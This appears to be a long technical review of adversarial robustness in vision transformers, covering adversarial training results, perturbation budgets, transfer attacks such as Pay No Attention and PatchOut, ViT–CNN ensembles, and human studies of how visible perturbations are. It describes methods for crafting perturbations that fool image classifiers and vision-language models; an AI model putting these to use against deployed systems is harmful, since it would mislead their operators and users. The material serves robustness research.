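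For years, the most robust models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were CNNs. RobustBench's top entry, a WideResNet, has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its best ViT variant, an XCiT-L12, has 57.58%. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% with ViT-L/2, which uses patches of only 2 by 2 pixels. On CIFAR-100 they reached 44.07%, compared with 42.67% for the top CNN on RobustBench.

The main ingredient was 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Wu and colleagues varied the proportion of synthetic images in the training of ViT-B/2 and tested the results with 40 steps of PGD:

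| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

A ViT trained without any real CIFAR-10 photographs was about 17 points more robust than one trained only on real ones. Tripling the number of epochs also raised ViT-B/2's accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.52%. Mo and colleagues had found no benefit from doubling their epochs, probably because their model was training repeatedly on the same 50,000 photographs.

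All of these robust accuracies are upper limits. On RobustBench, a WideResNet with an added component called MeanSparse kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. APGD with an approximate gradient for the new component then lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. No similar drop is known for ViT-L/2 or ViT-g/14, but a better attack could still lower their accuracies.

### The cost in clean accuracy

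Debenedetti and colleagues trained three sizes of XCiT with and without adversarial examples to measure how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. It fell from 80.36% to 72.34% for the small model, from 81.71% to 74.04% for the medium one and from 82.65% to 73.76% for the large one, a loss of eight or nine points. Rebuffi and colleagues' ViT-B/16 lost under six points.

Adversarial training probably lowered ViT-g/14's clean accuracy, even though its 83.9% is higher than that of many ordinary ViTs. A fair comparison would need an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same billion images, and such a model would probably be more accurate.

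Rebuffi and colleagues trained one network to be accurate on clean images or robust to attacks, though not both at the same time. They gave ViT-B/16 two class tokens, trained one with clean images and the other with attacked images, and shared all the remaining weights. The second token adds 768 parameters to a model of 86 million. With the clean token, the model correctly classified 83.56% of unperturbed images and 0.01% of attacked ones. With the other token, the figures were 77.69% and 49.87%. When they trained a single shared token on both kinds of image, clean accuracy was 82.37% and robust accuracy was zero.

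The user can also blend the two tokens to trade clean accuracy for robustness gradually. Because an attacker can perturb any image, a system that uses the clean token by default is as vulnerable as an ordinary model.

Training on attacked images can raise accuracy on clean images when the model has a separate token for the attacked ones, but a larger training budget can lower it instead. On DMLab, a set of images from a simulated 3D environment, ordinary training gave 55.66% clean accuracy. Adversarial training, tested with the clean token, gave 58.94% with a budget of one grey level and 53.64% with eight.

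### Below and above the training budget

Adversarial training makes an attack's success rate rise more slowly as the budget grows. Shao and colleagues' ordinary ViT-B/16 fell to 39.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of about a quarter of a grey level. Rebuffi and colleagues' adversarially trained model kept 54.15% at 4 grey levels, so its true accuracy at a quarter of a level must be at least that high. The ordinary model is therefore probably more accurate only at budgets far too small to store in an 8-bit file. Against any attacker who can change pixels by a whole grey level, adversarial training is worth the loss of clean accuracy.

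Above the training budget, robust accuracy keeps falling without a sudden drop. Debenedetti and colleagues raised ε for the XCiT-S12 that they had trained at 4/255, and reported a gradual decline to nearly zero:

| Budget | Robust accuracy, XCiT-S12 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.34% | – |
| 4 grey levels | 41.78% | 42% |
| 16 grey levels | About 0% | About 100% |

Accuracy falls by 7.6 points per grey level over the first 4 levels, and by about 3.5 points per level on average over the next 12. If the curve flattens steadily, accuracy at twice the training budget lies between about 11% and 28%, which would mean a success rate between 61% and 85%. Doubling the budget would therefore remove much of the protection, but not all.

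Debenedetti and colleagues ran this sweep to check for gradient masking, and the fall to zero is evidence against it. They also tried AutoAttack's other two attacks on the 2,345 images that survived both versions of APGD. FAB found one more adversarial image and Square Attack found none.

### Norms not used in training

A model trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations is partly robust in other norms too. Wang and colleagues compared models all trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, using attacks with a radius of 2 in ℓ2 and 75 in ℓ1.

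| Model | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.0% | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
| Swin-B | 76.2% | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem, 224 pixels | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same model, 320 pixels | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

ℓ1 attacks do the most damage, and the shape of the balls suggests why. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, an ℓ1 radius of 75 changes each value by about an eighth of a grey level, well inside the training budget. Concentrated, it can turn 25 pixels from black to white. An ℓ2 radius of 2 allows 1.3 grey levels per value if the change is even, or four values across the full range. Training at 4/255 never included an image in which any value changed by more than 4 grey levels.

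The rows for ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem, which Singh, Croce and Hein trained in 2023, show the effect of image size. The stem uses several small convolutions in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches. Testing the same weights at 320 pixels instead of 224 added 1.7 points in ℓ∞ but 9.2 in ℓ2 and 11.6 in ℓ1. The larger gains in ℓ2 and ℓ1 make sense because a fixed radius in those norms is a stricter limit on a larger image. Wang and colleagues finished training their two ViTs at 336 pixels. If they also tested the models at that size, part of the ViTs' large lead in ℓ2 and ℓ1 comes from the larger images.

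Debenedetti and colleagues also trained directly against ℓ2 attacks with a radius of 3, and the light recipe raised XCiT-S12's robust accuracy at that radius from 29.38% to 39.94%.

### A theory of budgets per token

Large models can fit their training images almost perfectly, and in adversarial training this often harms their accuracy on new attacked images. Overfitting is called benign when it does no such harm. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove that benign overfitting can occur in a simplified ViT, and that whether it does depends on the perturbation budget of each token.

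In their model of the data, one token carries the signal, a fixed vector for each of two classes. The two vectors have the same length ‖μ‖ and are at right angles to each other. All other tokens contain random noise with standard deviation σ in each entry. The attacker may move every token by an ℓ2 distance of up to τ. There are three regimes:

- **Small budgets**, up to the order of ‖μ‖ / log d, where d is the length of the queries and keys. Attention learns to favour the signal token, much as in ordinary training.
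- **Moderate budgets**, up to the order of ‖μ‖. The perturbations cancel what attention would have learned, so its weights stay nearly uniform and the ViT behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but needs a stronger signal or more training images, and more training steps by a factor equal to the number of tokens.
- **Budgets of ‖μ‖ or more.** Every classifier, whatever its design, has a robust error of at least 25%.

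In the first two regimes, the training loss under attack falls to any chosen target, and the error on new attacked images is at most

exp(−C · (‖μ‖ − τ)² / σ²)

for some constant C. This is their bound in a slightly simpler form. The budget acts as if it shortened the signal, and with τ = 0 the formula gives their bound for clean images.

The bound must fail before τ reaches ‖μ‖. The midpoint between the two signal vectors is 0.71‖μ‖ from each of them, so an attacker with that budget can make images from both classes identical, and every classifier then fails on at least half of them. This is consistent with the theorem, whose limits are given only up to unspecified constants.

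The assumptions are far from practice. The model has one attention layer and a fixed output layer, without residual connections or normalisation. The attack finds the true maximum at every step, which PGD does not. The number of tokens is fixed, and the number of entries in each token must grow faster than the square of the number of training images. That square is about 1.6 trillion for ImageNet, while a token in ViT-B/16 has 768 entries.

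In their synthetic experiments, Zhang and colleagues used at most 22 training samples of 16 tokens each and a budget of 5% of the signal strength. Robust accuracy changed sharply when the number of samples times the squared signal-to-noise ratio passed a fixed level, as the theorem predicts. They report the same pattern for noisy versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and for a full ViT-Base.

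At 4/255 in ℓ∞, the perturbation of each patch can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.43, but a photograph has no single signal vector whose length we could compare with that. We therefore cannot use the theorem to tell whether 4/255 is small or moderate. Jain and Dutta's adversarially trained ViT lost little clean accuracy when they made its attention almost uniform, which may point to the moderate regime, since a model in that regime would behave the same way. Measuring the attention weights directly at several training budgets would give much better evidence.

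## Perturbations computed on one model and used on another

An attacker without the target model's weights can use a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on another model, called the source. This usually requires a much larger perturbation budget than an attack that uses the target's weights. AutoAttack, with access to the weights, fooled ViT-B/16 on more than nine in ten images with a budget of less than one grey level. A perturbation of 16 grey levels computed on a CNN may leave most of a ViT's predictions unchanged.

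### Two gradients and two sets of errors

Write g for the gradient of the source's loss and h for the gradient of the target's loss. If the attacker takes a sign step of size ε on the source, the target's loss changes by about

ε(h₁ · sign(g₁) + … + hₙ · sign(gₙ)) = (2p − 1) · ε‖h‖₁,

where p is the share of ‖h‖₁ that comes from pixel values at which both gradients have the same sign. If they agree everywhere, p is 1 and the step works as well as a white-box step. If they agree only by chance, p is about 0.5 and the target's loss hardly changes. At p = 0.55 the attacker gets a tenth of the white-box gain, and would need ten times the budget to make up for it. An attack that takes 0.8 of a grey level with the target's weights would then take 8 without them. A ViT is not linear over such distances, so this is only a rough guide.

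A small norm ball may also contain some images that fool the source and others that fool the target, but none that fools both. Enlarging the ball can add images that fool both and never removes any. However, the attacker does not know which images these are, and PGD on the source may reach a different image in the ball.

A more thorough search on the source model can even make transfer worse. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested many of them under the same conditions. The attacks below used a ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16 grey levels, and all except FGSM took ten steps.

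| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16, a CNN | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

The basic iterative method fools the source twice as often as FGSM does, but fools the other models less often. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting to the source. The later steps exploit details of the source's gradient that other models do not share. These rates count every wrong answer, so part of the 7.5% may be mistakes the ViT makes without any attack.

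Momentum carries part of each step's direction into the next, so directions that recur across steps have more influence than those that appear only once. It may also make the perturbation larger, because pixel values reverse direction less often and more of them reach the edge of the ball in ten steps of ε/10.

MEF searches for images whose neighbours also have a high loss, while OPS uses gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image. Both favour perturbations that don't depend on the source model's exact behaviour at a single point. Such methods compute several gradients per step, so ten steps take much more computation than ten of the basic method.

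### Why transfer studies use 16 grey levels

Wang and colleagues describe a budget of 16/255 as common practice, and four other studies of ViTs use it. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, took it from earlier transfer attacks on CNNs, and *TESSER* (2025) also refers to prior work. The other two studies are *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) and *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025). All four run ten steps of 1.6 grey levels each.

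There is a practical reason to test transfer attacks with a large budget, though it doesn't explain why the number should be 16 rather than 12 or 20. The basic iterative method fools few ViTs at 16 grey levels when the source is a CNN, and at 4, many transfer attacks might score too close to zero to be ranked. In white-box tests, success rates are too high to rank attacks easily, because every ordinary model fails at 16 and nearly all images are misclassified even at 4. The larger budget also permits changes that people may notice, so a transfer rate at 16/255 and a white-box rate at 4/255 describe different threats.

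### Transfer between ViTs and CNNs

Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer in both directions between ViTs, ResNets and BiT models. For each pair of models, they used 1,000 images that both classified correctly, so that mistakes made without an attack did not count. They attacked the source model with FGSM, PGD and MIM, and reported the result of whichever attack fooled the target model most often. They used the same budgets as in their white-box tests, about 8 grey levels for the two CIFAR datasets and 16 for ImageNet.

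Perturbations made on BiT-M-R50x1 fooled ViT-L/16 on 5.7% of images for CIFAR-10, 15.5% for CIFAR-100 and 11.8% for ImageNet. Perturbations made on ViT-L/16 fooled BiT-M-R50x1 on 42.5%, 47.6% and 34.3%, respectively. These ImageNet figures are for the ViT-L/16 that takes 512×512-pixel images. With the 224-pixel version, the ImageNet rates were 8.4% from BiT to ViT and 40.0% from ViT to BiT.

The table gives more of the ImageNet results, with the source in the first column and the targets across the top:

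| Source | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16, 224 | ViT-L/16, 512 | BiT-M-R50x1 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 39.6% | 40.8% | 44.0% |
| ViT-L/16, 224 | 90.9% | – | 64.5% | 40.0% | 43.7% |
| ViT-L/16, 512 | 28.0% | 43.4% | – | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 9.8% | 8.4% | 11.8% | – | 24.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 24.7% | 55.3% | – |

Perturbations transfer best between similar models. Those computed on either ViT-B/16 or the 224-pixel ViT-L/16 fool the other about nine times in ten, but the rates fall sharply when the image sizes differ, perhaps partly because resizing can cancel part of a perturbation. Transfer can also be weak within a model family. Perturbations computed on BiT-M-R50x1 fooled the much larger BiT-M-R152x4 only 24.9% of the time.

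ViTs could have the advantage in these transfers because they are better sources, harder targets or both. Testing against ResNet-50, from a third model family, helps separate these explanations. ViT-B/16 was a better source than BiT-M-R50x1. ResNet-50 misclassified 44.0% of the images attacked on ViT-B/16 but only 24.7% of those attacked on BiT-M-R50x1, even though BiT is also a CNN. ViT-B/16 was also a harder target, as perturbations computed on ResNet-50 fooled it on 23.8% of images and BiT-M-R50x1 on 55.3%.

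More recent attacks still show this asymmetry. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that every method it compared succeeded much less often when perturbations computed on Inception-v3 were applied to ViT-B/16 than in the opposite direction.

### Larger radii

Shao and colleagues varied the budget in their transfer test, up to a radius of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. They used only FGSM, because earlier work had found that single-step attacks transfer better than iterated ones. Perturbations made on CNNs rarely fooled ViTs, while those made on ViTs transferred better to other models. At large radii, ViT perturbations could fool CNNs more often than perturbations from other CNNs did. The paper reports these results as heat maps of error rates, which include mistakes the models make without an attack.

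Their explanation again involves sharp, high-frequency patterns. If these are specific to each model, a perturbation that relies on them will not transfer. ViTs respond less to such patterns, so an attack on a ViT has to make smoother changes, which other models also respond to. Shao and colleagues suspect that these changes need a larger radius. The explanation fits the earlier finding that perturbations computed on plain ViTs survive JPEG compression better than those computed on a ResNet-50, though neither result shows directly that smoothness causes the transfer.

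Later transfer studies of ViTs mostly keep ε fixed, but *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tests values of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 grey levels on medical images. Curl and colleagues transferred the perturbations among four CNNs and, separately, among three ViTs. Across these values, the success rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for the CNNs and between 91.4% and 92.8% for the ViTs. They conclude that success is largely independent of perturbation size.

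A more likely explanation is that the models were already wrong before the attack. They had ImageNet weights and were not fine-tuned on the medical images, so they had never learned to distinguish skin lesions or retinal diseases. The success rate counted every misclassified image, including those the model would have misclassified without an attack. On chest X-rays, the success rate against the ViTs reached 100% for both white-box and transferred attacks. These curves are therefore no evidence that a ViT trained for the task would be as vulnerable at 2 grey levels as at 32.

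### A ViT and a CNN together

When perturbations transfer poorly between two models, choosing one of the models at random to classify each image may work as a defence. Mahmood and colleagues tried this with a ViT-L/16 and a large BiT model. On ImageNet, an attack on the ViT alone fools the ViT every time and the BiT model 26.3% of the time, so its average success rate against the pair is about 63%.

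An attacker who knows both models' weights can fool both more often by computing the perturbation from a combination of their gradients. An attack of this kind, which also uses the ViT's attention weights, succeeded on 74.0% of images for CIFAR-10, 84.4% for CIFAR-100 and 91.8% for ImageNet. The norm ball therefore often contains images that fool both models, even though an attack computed on one tends to fail on the other.

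The ensemble did better when the attacker lacked the weights. Against an attack that could query the system 10,000 times per image, the ensemble raised robust accuracy by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. In another test, the attacker had all of CIFAR-10's training data and trained a ViT to imitate the ensemble. Perturbations computed on this imitation left the ensemble with 57% accuracy, 26.2 points higher than a single model's.

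Part of the gain against query-based attacks may come from the random choice. The same image can receive different answers, which disrupts attacks that rely on consistent ones, though an attacker could reduce this effect by repeating each query. The transfer results date from 2021. Since then, OPS perturbations computed on a single ResNet-50 have fooled a ViT on about nine in ten images, so a defence that relies on CNN perturbations failing to fool ViTs is now much weaker.

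### Leaving attention out of the gradient

Wei and colleagues adapted transfer attacks to the structure of ViTs. Their first change, Pay No Attention (PNA), runs the model normally but treats the attention weights as fixed during backpropagation. Of the gradient's two routes through attention, it keeps the one through the values and discards the one through the weights, so the attack receives

the sum of Aᵢⱼ dvⱼ, without the sum of dAᵢⱼ vⱼ.

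Wei and colleagues give two reasons why discarding the route through the attention weights helps perturbations transfer. First, the way a model shifts its attention is highly specific to that model, so a perturbation that relies on it is less likely to work on other models. Second, attention weights depend on pairs of patches, and earlier research had found that perturbations transfer less well when their parts depend strongly on one another. Without this route, the attack works more on each patch separately. The success rate was lower when they discarded the route in only some of the twelve blocks than when they discarded it in all of them.

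The size of the effect is surprising, because Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the weights was only 3% to 8% as large as the gradient through the other route in most layers. But small differences can build up over twelve blocks, and a sign step ignores the size of each gradient entry, so removing a small term can change the direction of many steps.

### Updating some of the patches

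The second change, PatchOut, randomly selects 130 of the 196 patches at each step. The attack applies the perturbation only in those patches and updates it only there. The perturbation therefore has to fool the source model with many different subsets of its patches, so it cannot depend on one exact arrangement. Wei and colleagues compare this to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting.

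On average, PatchOut updates each patch in 6.6 of the ten steps. At 1.6 grey levels per step, a typical pixel value can move about 10.6 levels, not the full 16. A third component may make up for this by adding 0.1 times the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to the loss, which rewards moving farther from the original. If the attack takes the sign of this combined gradient, the term also pushes values in the unselected patches further in whatever direction they have already moved.

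Wei and colleagues tested the components on 2,000 images, with ViT-B/16 as the source and a budget of 16 grey levels. The table gives average success rates on other models:

| Components | Other ViTs | Ordinary CNNs | Robustly trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (basic iterative method) | 27.0% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| PatchOut | 34.9% | 12.6% | 7.1% |
| ℓ2 term | 37.8% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| PNA | 42.5% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
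| PatchOut and ℓ2 term | 48.8% | 24.6% | 14.7% |
| PNA and ℓ2 term | 49.7% | 22.4% | 13.5% |
| All three | 59.2% | 36.2% | 23.9% |

Of the components used alone, PNA helps most. The ℓ2 term is not specific to ViTs, yet it helps more than PatchOut, which suggests that the basic attack left much of its perturbation budget unused. Some of the gain from combining the components could therefore come from larger perturbations within the same budget, rather than from less dependence on the source model.

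Momentum is a stronger baseline than the basic method. In their main comparison, Wei and colleagues used one image per class, all of which every model classified correctly, and averaged the results over four source ViTs. On ordinary CNNs, the basic method succeeded 14.2% of the time, momentum alone 35.6% and the new method's three components together 42.6%. On robustly trained CNNs, the new method hardly improved on momentum, succeeding 22.4% of the time compared with 21.5%.

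*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) changes the source model's forward pass, whereas PNA changes only the gradient computation in the backward pass. With ViT-B as the source, its perturbations fooled six CNNs 84.3% of the time on average, compared with 68.8% for PNA combined with PatchOut and 50.9% for momentum alone. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* computes perturbations on four ViTs at once and reports an average success rate of 88.3% on CNNs with a budget of 16 grey levels.

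### Adversarially trained models as sources

The choice of source model can matter as much as the attack. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. They tested transfer from four small models to eight larger ones, using both versions of each. Their attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged over darker copies of the image. They ran it on 2,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16 grey levels.

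They report the targets' remaining accuracy. Because adversarially trained targets start from a lower clean accuracy, 64.3% on average compared with 78.3%, the table also gives the success rates that follow from these figures:

| Source | Target | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 32.9% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 48.1% | 25% |
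| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 80% |

Adversarially trained sources are more effective against both kinds of target. To explain this, Awad and colleagues examined which pixels influenced a CNN's predictions. The ordinary version relied on details such as feather texture, while the adversarially trained one relied more on the bird's head, body and legs. Many models use such features, so a perturbation that disrupts them is more likely to transfer. The evidence for this mechanism consists of a few example images, so it is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

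The results for ViT-B/16 as the target include an exception. These are again success rates calculated from the reported accuracies:

| Source | Ordinary target, ordinary source | Ordinary target, robust source | Robust target, ordinary source | Robust target, robust source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 37% | 59% | 20% | 68% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 48% | 65% | 22% | 75% |
| MobileNetV2 | 28% | 52% | 16% | 71% |
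| ViT-Tiny/16 | 60% | 53% | 29% | 90% |

The first three sources are CNNs, and adversarial training makes each of them a much better source against either ViT. Against an ordinary ViT-B/16, however, the ordinary ViT-Tiny is a better source than the robust one. When source and target are so similar, even details specific to that kind of model may carry over.

Awad and colleagues warn that widespread adversarial training could make models as a group more vulnerable, because each robust model gives attackers a better source for computing perturbations. But an attacker can train a robust source, or download one that Awad's team released, whatever models other people deploy. The more immediate concern is for someone choosing a model to deploy, because in this test adversarial training protected well against perturbations from ordinary sources but made models more vulnerable to those from robust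 sources.

The budget may explain part of that reversal. They trained with ε = 2/255 (2 grey levels) but attacked with 16/255. In a white-box test with 20 steps of PGD, the adversarially trained ViT-B/16 kept 36.4% accuracy at 2 grey levels, 13.7% at 4 and 7.8% at 5. At 16, little of its protection should remain against a perturbation that follows a similar gradient. They compared sources only at 16 grey levels, so it is unknown whether an adversarially trained target would also do worse than an ordinary one at 2 or 4.

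## What people can see at each budget

Budgets in attack studies range from a fraction of a grey level to 16 or more, and many researchers assume such changes are invisible without checking. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 bounded the change with a pixel norm. About half of the 27 used the norm because other papers had, and a fifth relied on the assumption, without evidence, that it matched human perception.

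Researchers measure visibility by showing people attacked and unaltered images and comparing how often they report a change in each kind.

### Texture, size and viewing conditions

Suppose a perturbation moves every pixel value up or down by 8 grey levels. It only slightly changes the texture of grass, where neighbouring pixels may already differ by 30 or 40 levels, but it adds visible grain to a clear sky, where neighbours differ by one level. An ℓ∞ budget allows the same change in both places, and PGD's sign steps tend to use much of the budget in both.

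Sen and colleagues measured how much the location, area and pattern of a perturbation affect its visibility. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Each participant saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat at 299 by 299 pixels, and used the arrow keys to strengthen or weaken a perturbation until it was just noticeable. The table gives median thresholds, the last three calculated from the norms they report.

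| Photograph | Change | Just noticeable at |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 288 red values at random positions | 62 grey levels |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 grey levels |
| Cat | All colours in a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 grey levels |
| Cat | All colours in a square of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 grey levels |
| Macaw | Every value, moved towards mid-grey | 8.5 grey levels |
| Panda | FGSM perturbation | About 4 grey levels |
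| Macaw | PGD perturbation | About 2 grey levels (root mean square) |

The first two rows show that no pixel norm measures visibility exactly. If a perturbation changes s values by the same amount a, its p-norm is a · s^(1/p). Both of these perturbations change 288 values, so they would have the same threshold if any p-norm matched perception, but the thresholds were 62 and 37. Sen and colleagues also rejected SSIM (a structural similarity score) and a distance based on a deep network's features. The 3-norm came closest of the measures they tried.

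Image size also affects how visible a perturbation is. Enlarging a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image on a screen turns each pixel into a visible block, so the perturbation looks like coarse specks. A 224 by 224 image displayed at the same size has 49 times as many pixels, and the eye blends more of them together.

Viewers also notice perturbations more easily if they have time to search the smooth areas, or an original to compare with. Sen and colleagues' participants had both, and could flip between stronger and weaker versions of the same picture. Their thresholds for FGSM and PGD are therefore probably lower than those of someone who sees only the attacked image.

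### With the original alongside

In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) showed 36 people 31 pairs of images, with the original on the left and the attacked version on the right. The attacks targeted models that locate people's joints in photographs. Participants rated each pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference that did not annoy them, and 3 if the difference annoyed them.

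| Budget in grey levels | Mean rating | Published chance of noticing | Share of ratings of 2 or 3 implied by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.0% | 7–14% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.1% | 8–15% |
| 4 | 1.44 | 17.3% | 22–44% |
| 8 | 1.96 | 47.9% | 48–96% |
| 16 | 2.54 | 77.9% | 77–100% |
| 32 | 2.86 | 97.8% | 93–100% |

The published chances of seeing a difference are too low at the small budgets. Shah and colleagues assumed that the ratings follow a normal distribution, and their figures match the part of that distribution above 2. But a rating of exactly 2 also means the person saw a difference. If a share n of the ratings is 2 or 3 and the rest are 1, the mean lies between 1 + n and 1 + 2n, which gives the ranges in the last column. At 16 grey levels, the mean also implies that at least 54% of the ratings were 3, more than twice the published 25.4% for an annoying difference.

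Shah and colleagues do not mention including any pairs of identical images, so some people may have reported differences that did not exist. The ratings at 1 and 2 grey levels are almost the same, which suggests that most of the differences reported at those budgets were false alarms. If the 31 pairs were spread evenly over the six budgets, each budget had only about five, and a few photographs with large smooth backgrounds could have shifted the results. The rise in ratings from 4 to 16 grey levels is still too large to doubt.

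### Brief views and single images

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed online participants one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then another image for a second. Participants said whether the two images were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. The perturbations for each attack were generated against ResNet-50 models trained to resist it. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

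In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), viewers saw 25 attacked and 25 unaltered images in random order, with no originals for comparison, and labelled each one perturbed or clean. The perturbations came from a set of ViT image encoders, and none of the other viewer studies here used ViTs. Averaged over ten groups of viewers, people spotted 42% of the attacked images at a budget of 16 grey levels and 27.4% at 8.

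These percentages include lucky guesses. Viewers also labelled 2% of the clean images as perturbed in the test at 16 levels, and 6.9% in the test at 8. Suppose people really see the change in a share v of attacked images, and in the rest report one as often as they do for clean images, at rate f. The share they report is then h = v + (1 − v)f, so

v = (h − f) / (1 − f).

| Study | Budget in grey levels | Reported as changed | False alarms | Seen, after correction |
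|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 2 | 7% | 4.1% | 3% |
| | 4 | 11% | 4.1% | 7% |
| | 8 | 39% | 4.1% | 36% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 22% |
| | 16 | 42% | 2% | 41% |

In Zhao and colleagues' study, doubling the budget from 8 to 16 levels nearly doubled the share of images in which people saw the change, from 22% to 41% after correcting for guessing. The effect looks smaller in the uncorrected figures because viewers guessed more often at 8 levels. At 16 levels, viewers still missed the change in more than half of the perturbed images, even though they knew that some images were perturbed.

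At 8 levels, as expected, people noticed the perturbation more often when they could compare the image with the original, even when they saw each for only a second (36% compared with 22%). But the studies also used different attacks and photographs, so seeing the original may not account for the whole difference.

Zhao and colleagues' second test shows how much visibility depends on the attack when the budget is fixed. Ten people saw 40 perturbed images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16 grey levels. They were falsely told that only half were perturbed, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and 30% and 32% from the other two. Because they had to pick exactly half, these figures rank the attacks by visibility but are not detection rates.

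### LPIPS and SSIM

Viewer studies are slow, so researchers often use a calculated distance instead. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows at the same positions in two images, and gives 1 if the images are identical. LPIPS compares the two images' features in a neural network, usually AlexNet in Laidlaw and colleagues' version. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run both images through the network and keep the activations of five layers.
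2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of activations to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's activations by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join everything into one long vector φ(x) for each image, and take the ℓ2 distance between the two vectors.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how often viewers reported a difference. Even when computed with an untrained network, LPIPS correlated with their answers more strongly than pixel ℓ2 distance did.

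This result is compatible with that of Sen and colleagues, who rejected a network-based distance, because the two studies tested different things. Laidlaw and colleagues averaged over all images from each attack at each strength, so their correlation shows that LPIPS ranks kinds of attack well, but not that it can predict in which photographs people will notice the attack. Sen and colleagues tested whether every just-noticeable change to an image lies at the same distance from the original. A measure can fail this much stricter test and still be useful for comparing attacks.

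For 8 grey levels, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, report both measures. Their attack leaves the model's answer to a question about a picture unchanged but alters how confident the model appears to be. They compared the attacked pictures with two harmless edits:

| Change to the picture | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
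| Attack at 8 grey levels | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| JPEG compression, quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack's average LPIPS is about the same as the crop's and eleven times that of light compression. The crop causes by far the largest change in SSIM, because cropping and resizing moves edges to slightly different positions. A person might miss such a shift but see grain in a smooth background, so a similar LPIPS does not mean that the attack is as hard to notice as the crop. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that the perturbation is perceptible on close inspection in a minority of pictures. Individual LPIPS values vary widely, reaching 0.385 in the worst case.

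They also ran the attack at 2, 4 and 16 grey levels. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, it pushed the models' internal features in the same direction at every budget, including 2 levels, where Laidlaw and colleagues' viewers noticed almost nothing. The effect may be weaker at that budget.

### What each increase in ε buys

The next table compares attack success with visibility. The figures for ViT-B/16 and the adversarially trained XCiT-S12 come from the earlier sweeps by Shao and colleagues and Debenedetti and colleagues, respectively. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes to resist ℓ∞ attacks.

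| Budget in grey levels | Ordinary ViT-B/16 fooled | Robust XCiT-S12 fooled | Robust ResNet-50 fooled | Change seen by viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | At least 99% | At most 42% | 15% | 3% |
| 4 | 100% | 42% | 32% | 7% |
| 8 | 100% | 61–85% | 46% | 36% |
| 16 | 100% | About 100% | – | 41%, without the original |

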